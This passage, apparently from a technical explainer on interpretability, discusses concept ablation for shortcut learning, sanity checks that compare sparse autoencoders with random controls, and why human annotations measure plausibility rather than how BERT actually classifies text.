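Removing the units moved the classifier most of the way from relying on gender to relying on occupation. The 27-point rise in accuracy is much stronger evidence than a high flip rate, because an ablation that only damages the hidden state can flip many predictions but is very unlikely to raise accuracy that much. The human judgements also worked well for choosing units. When the team instead used labelled, balanced data to pick the 55 units most responsible for predicting gender, occupation accuracy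 was the same and worst-group accuracy was lower, at 62.9%.

The result applies to the 55 units as a group. It does not establish that every unit was named correctly, because a few wrong judgements would barely change the totals. The people judging the units also had an easier task than someone facing an unexplained error, because the team had designed the shortcut and it held for every training example. With the AFP tag, nobody would know in advance which concepts to suspect.

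The finding also held with a second way of choosing the units. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reran the experiment with a sparse linear classifier that ranks SAE units by their weights, followed by a manual search for those related to gender. Occupation accuracy was similar to that of Marks and colleagues or slightly better, and agreement with gender was again close to 50%. The new method needed fewer units and much less computing time.

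The equivalent test for the news classifier would be to ablate the World concept on both sports reports that carry the AFP tag and genuine world news. If the concept causes the errors, the classifier should label more of the sports reports as Sports, while its predictions for world news should stay the same. If predictions change for both kinds of article, the classifier uses the concept to recognise world news in general, and removing it does not fix the classifier.

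### Using concepts that should mean nothing

A method can also look good because the test is too easy. Running the test on concepts that should fail it can reveal this. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built three deliberately weakened versions of the SAE. The first has random concept directions that stay fixed during training. The second has a random encoder, so chance largely decides which inputs activate each unit. The third starts with random directions that can move only slightly, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting positions.

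These are the results for one kind of SAE in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three training runs:

| SAE | Share of variance reconstructed | Accuracy of the best single unit at detecting a concept | Score for targeted edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions close to random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

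The detection tasks include recognising news topics and occupations, and guessing would score 0.5. For the edits, the team tried to change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language spoken there. They also had a language model describe 200 units from each SAE and use the descriptions to predict which texts would activate each unit. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the one with nearly random directions. So a convincing description that passes an automated check is little evidence that training found something real. Similarly, Bolukbasi and colleagues saw coherent patterns along random directions in BERT.

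Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the crippled versions match fully trained SAEs, but their figures support only a weaker claim. Across two models and three layers, fully trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on detection, 20 of 30 on edits and all 30 on reconstruction. The edit score is also of little use outside the layer in the table. It averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving the others alone, so an edit that did nothing would get about 0.5. In the other two layers, every SAE, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.53.

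The controls can also learn something meaningful, because each trains some part of the SAE. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start $w$ can be written as $0.8\,w + 0.6\,u$, where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $w$. Training can therefore still give it a cosine of 0.6 with a real pattern in the hidden states. The versions with a fixed part are the cleaner controls, and they did clearly worse on most measures.

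The team's other experiment used artificial hidden states generated from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others, so the correct answer was known. They trained four kinds of SAE on these states. All four reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones. The TopK version, the kind that ClassifSAE builds on, recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct hidden states well while missing most of the directions in them, and a rare concept like an agency tag is the kind it would miss. The 43% may be too optimistic, because TopK had no such advantage over its weakened versions on Gemma's real hidden states.

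Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising how people evaluate SAEs, not the SAEs themselves. They recommend training the weakened versions on the same data, scoring them on the same measures, repeating this with several random starts, and examining the gap on each measure separately. For a text classifier, the control should also go through the same selection. Anyone who shows the best 20 of several thousand concepts should compare them with the best 20 from an SAE with random directions, because a large enough collection will contain some units that fit any class by chance. The comparison should use the measures the explanation depends on, such as the flip rate and the fall in class probability when the highlighted tokens are removed. A random control can show that a good score is meaningless, but a concept that beats the control may still have the wrong name.

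### Why human answers are a different kind of key

Asking people which words matter would be much less work. Zhao and colleagues asked four annotators in their study of AG News highlights, and the words the annotators picked scored about twice as high with HI-Concept as with ConceptSHAP.

The annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.41. Kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

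where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 0.41 means that they got 41% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. For a Business item about Google's share price, for instance, one person chose "devalued", "shares" and "price", while another chose "google" instead of "price". Zhao and colleagues counted every word that anyone had picked as correct.

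Even perfect agreement among people would not have shown that they were right about BERT. Suppose a review with a planted cue calls a film wonderful, contains "#0", and is classified as negative. Most people would search the review for a complaint and dismiss "#0" as a typing error, so they might all agree on the wrong cause. A method that highlighted the complaint would then score better against their answers than one that highlighted "#0", the real cause.

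The same gap exists without any planted tokens. In CEBaB, changing the service from bad to good raised people's ratings of a review by 0.98 stars on average, but raised the BERT classifier's prediction by 1.42. For food, the increases were almost the same, at 1.84 and 1.90. People who used their own ratings to estimate the effect of service on the classifier would have underestimated it by about a third.

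Human answers therefore measure plausibility. They are least likely to agree with the model when it has learned a shortcut, which is when an explanation is most needed. The study suggests that readers would find HI-Concept's highlights more sensible than ConceptSHAP's, but it doesn't show whether BERT used those words. An occlusion test on the same 100 texts could have helped to answer that.
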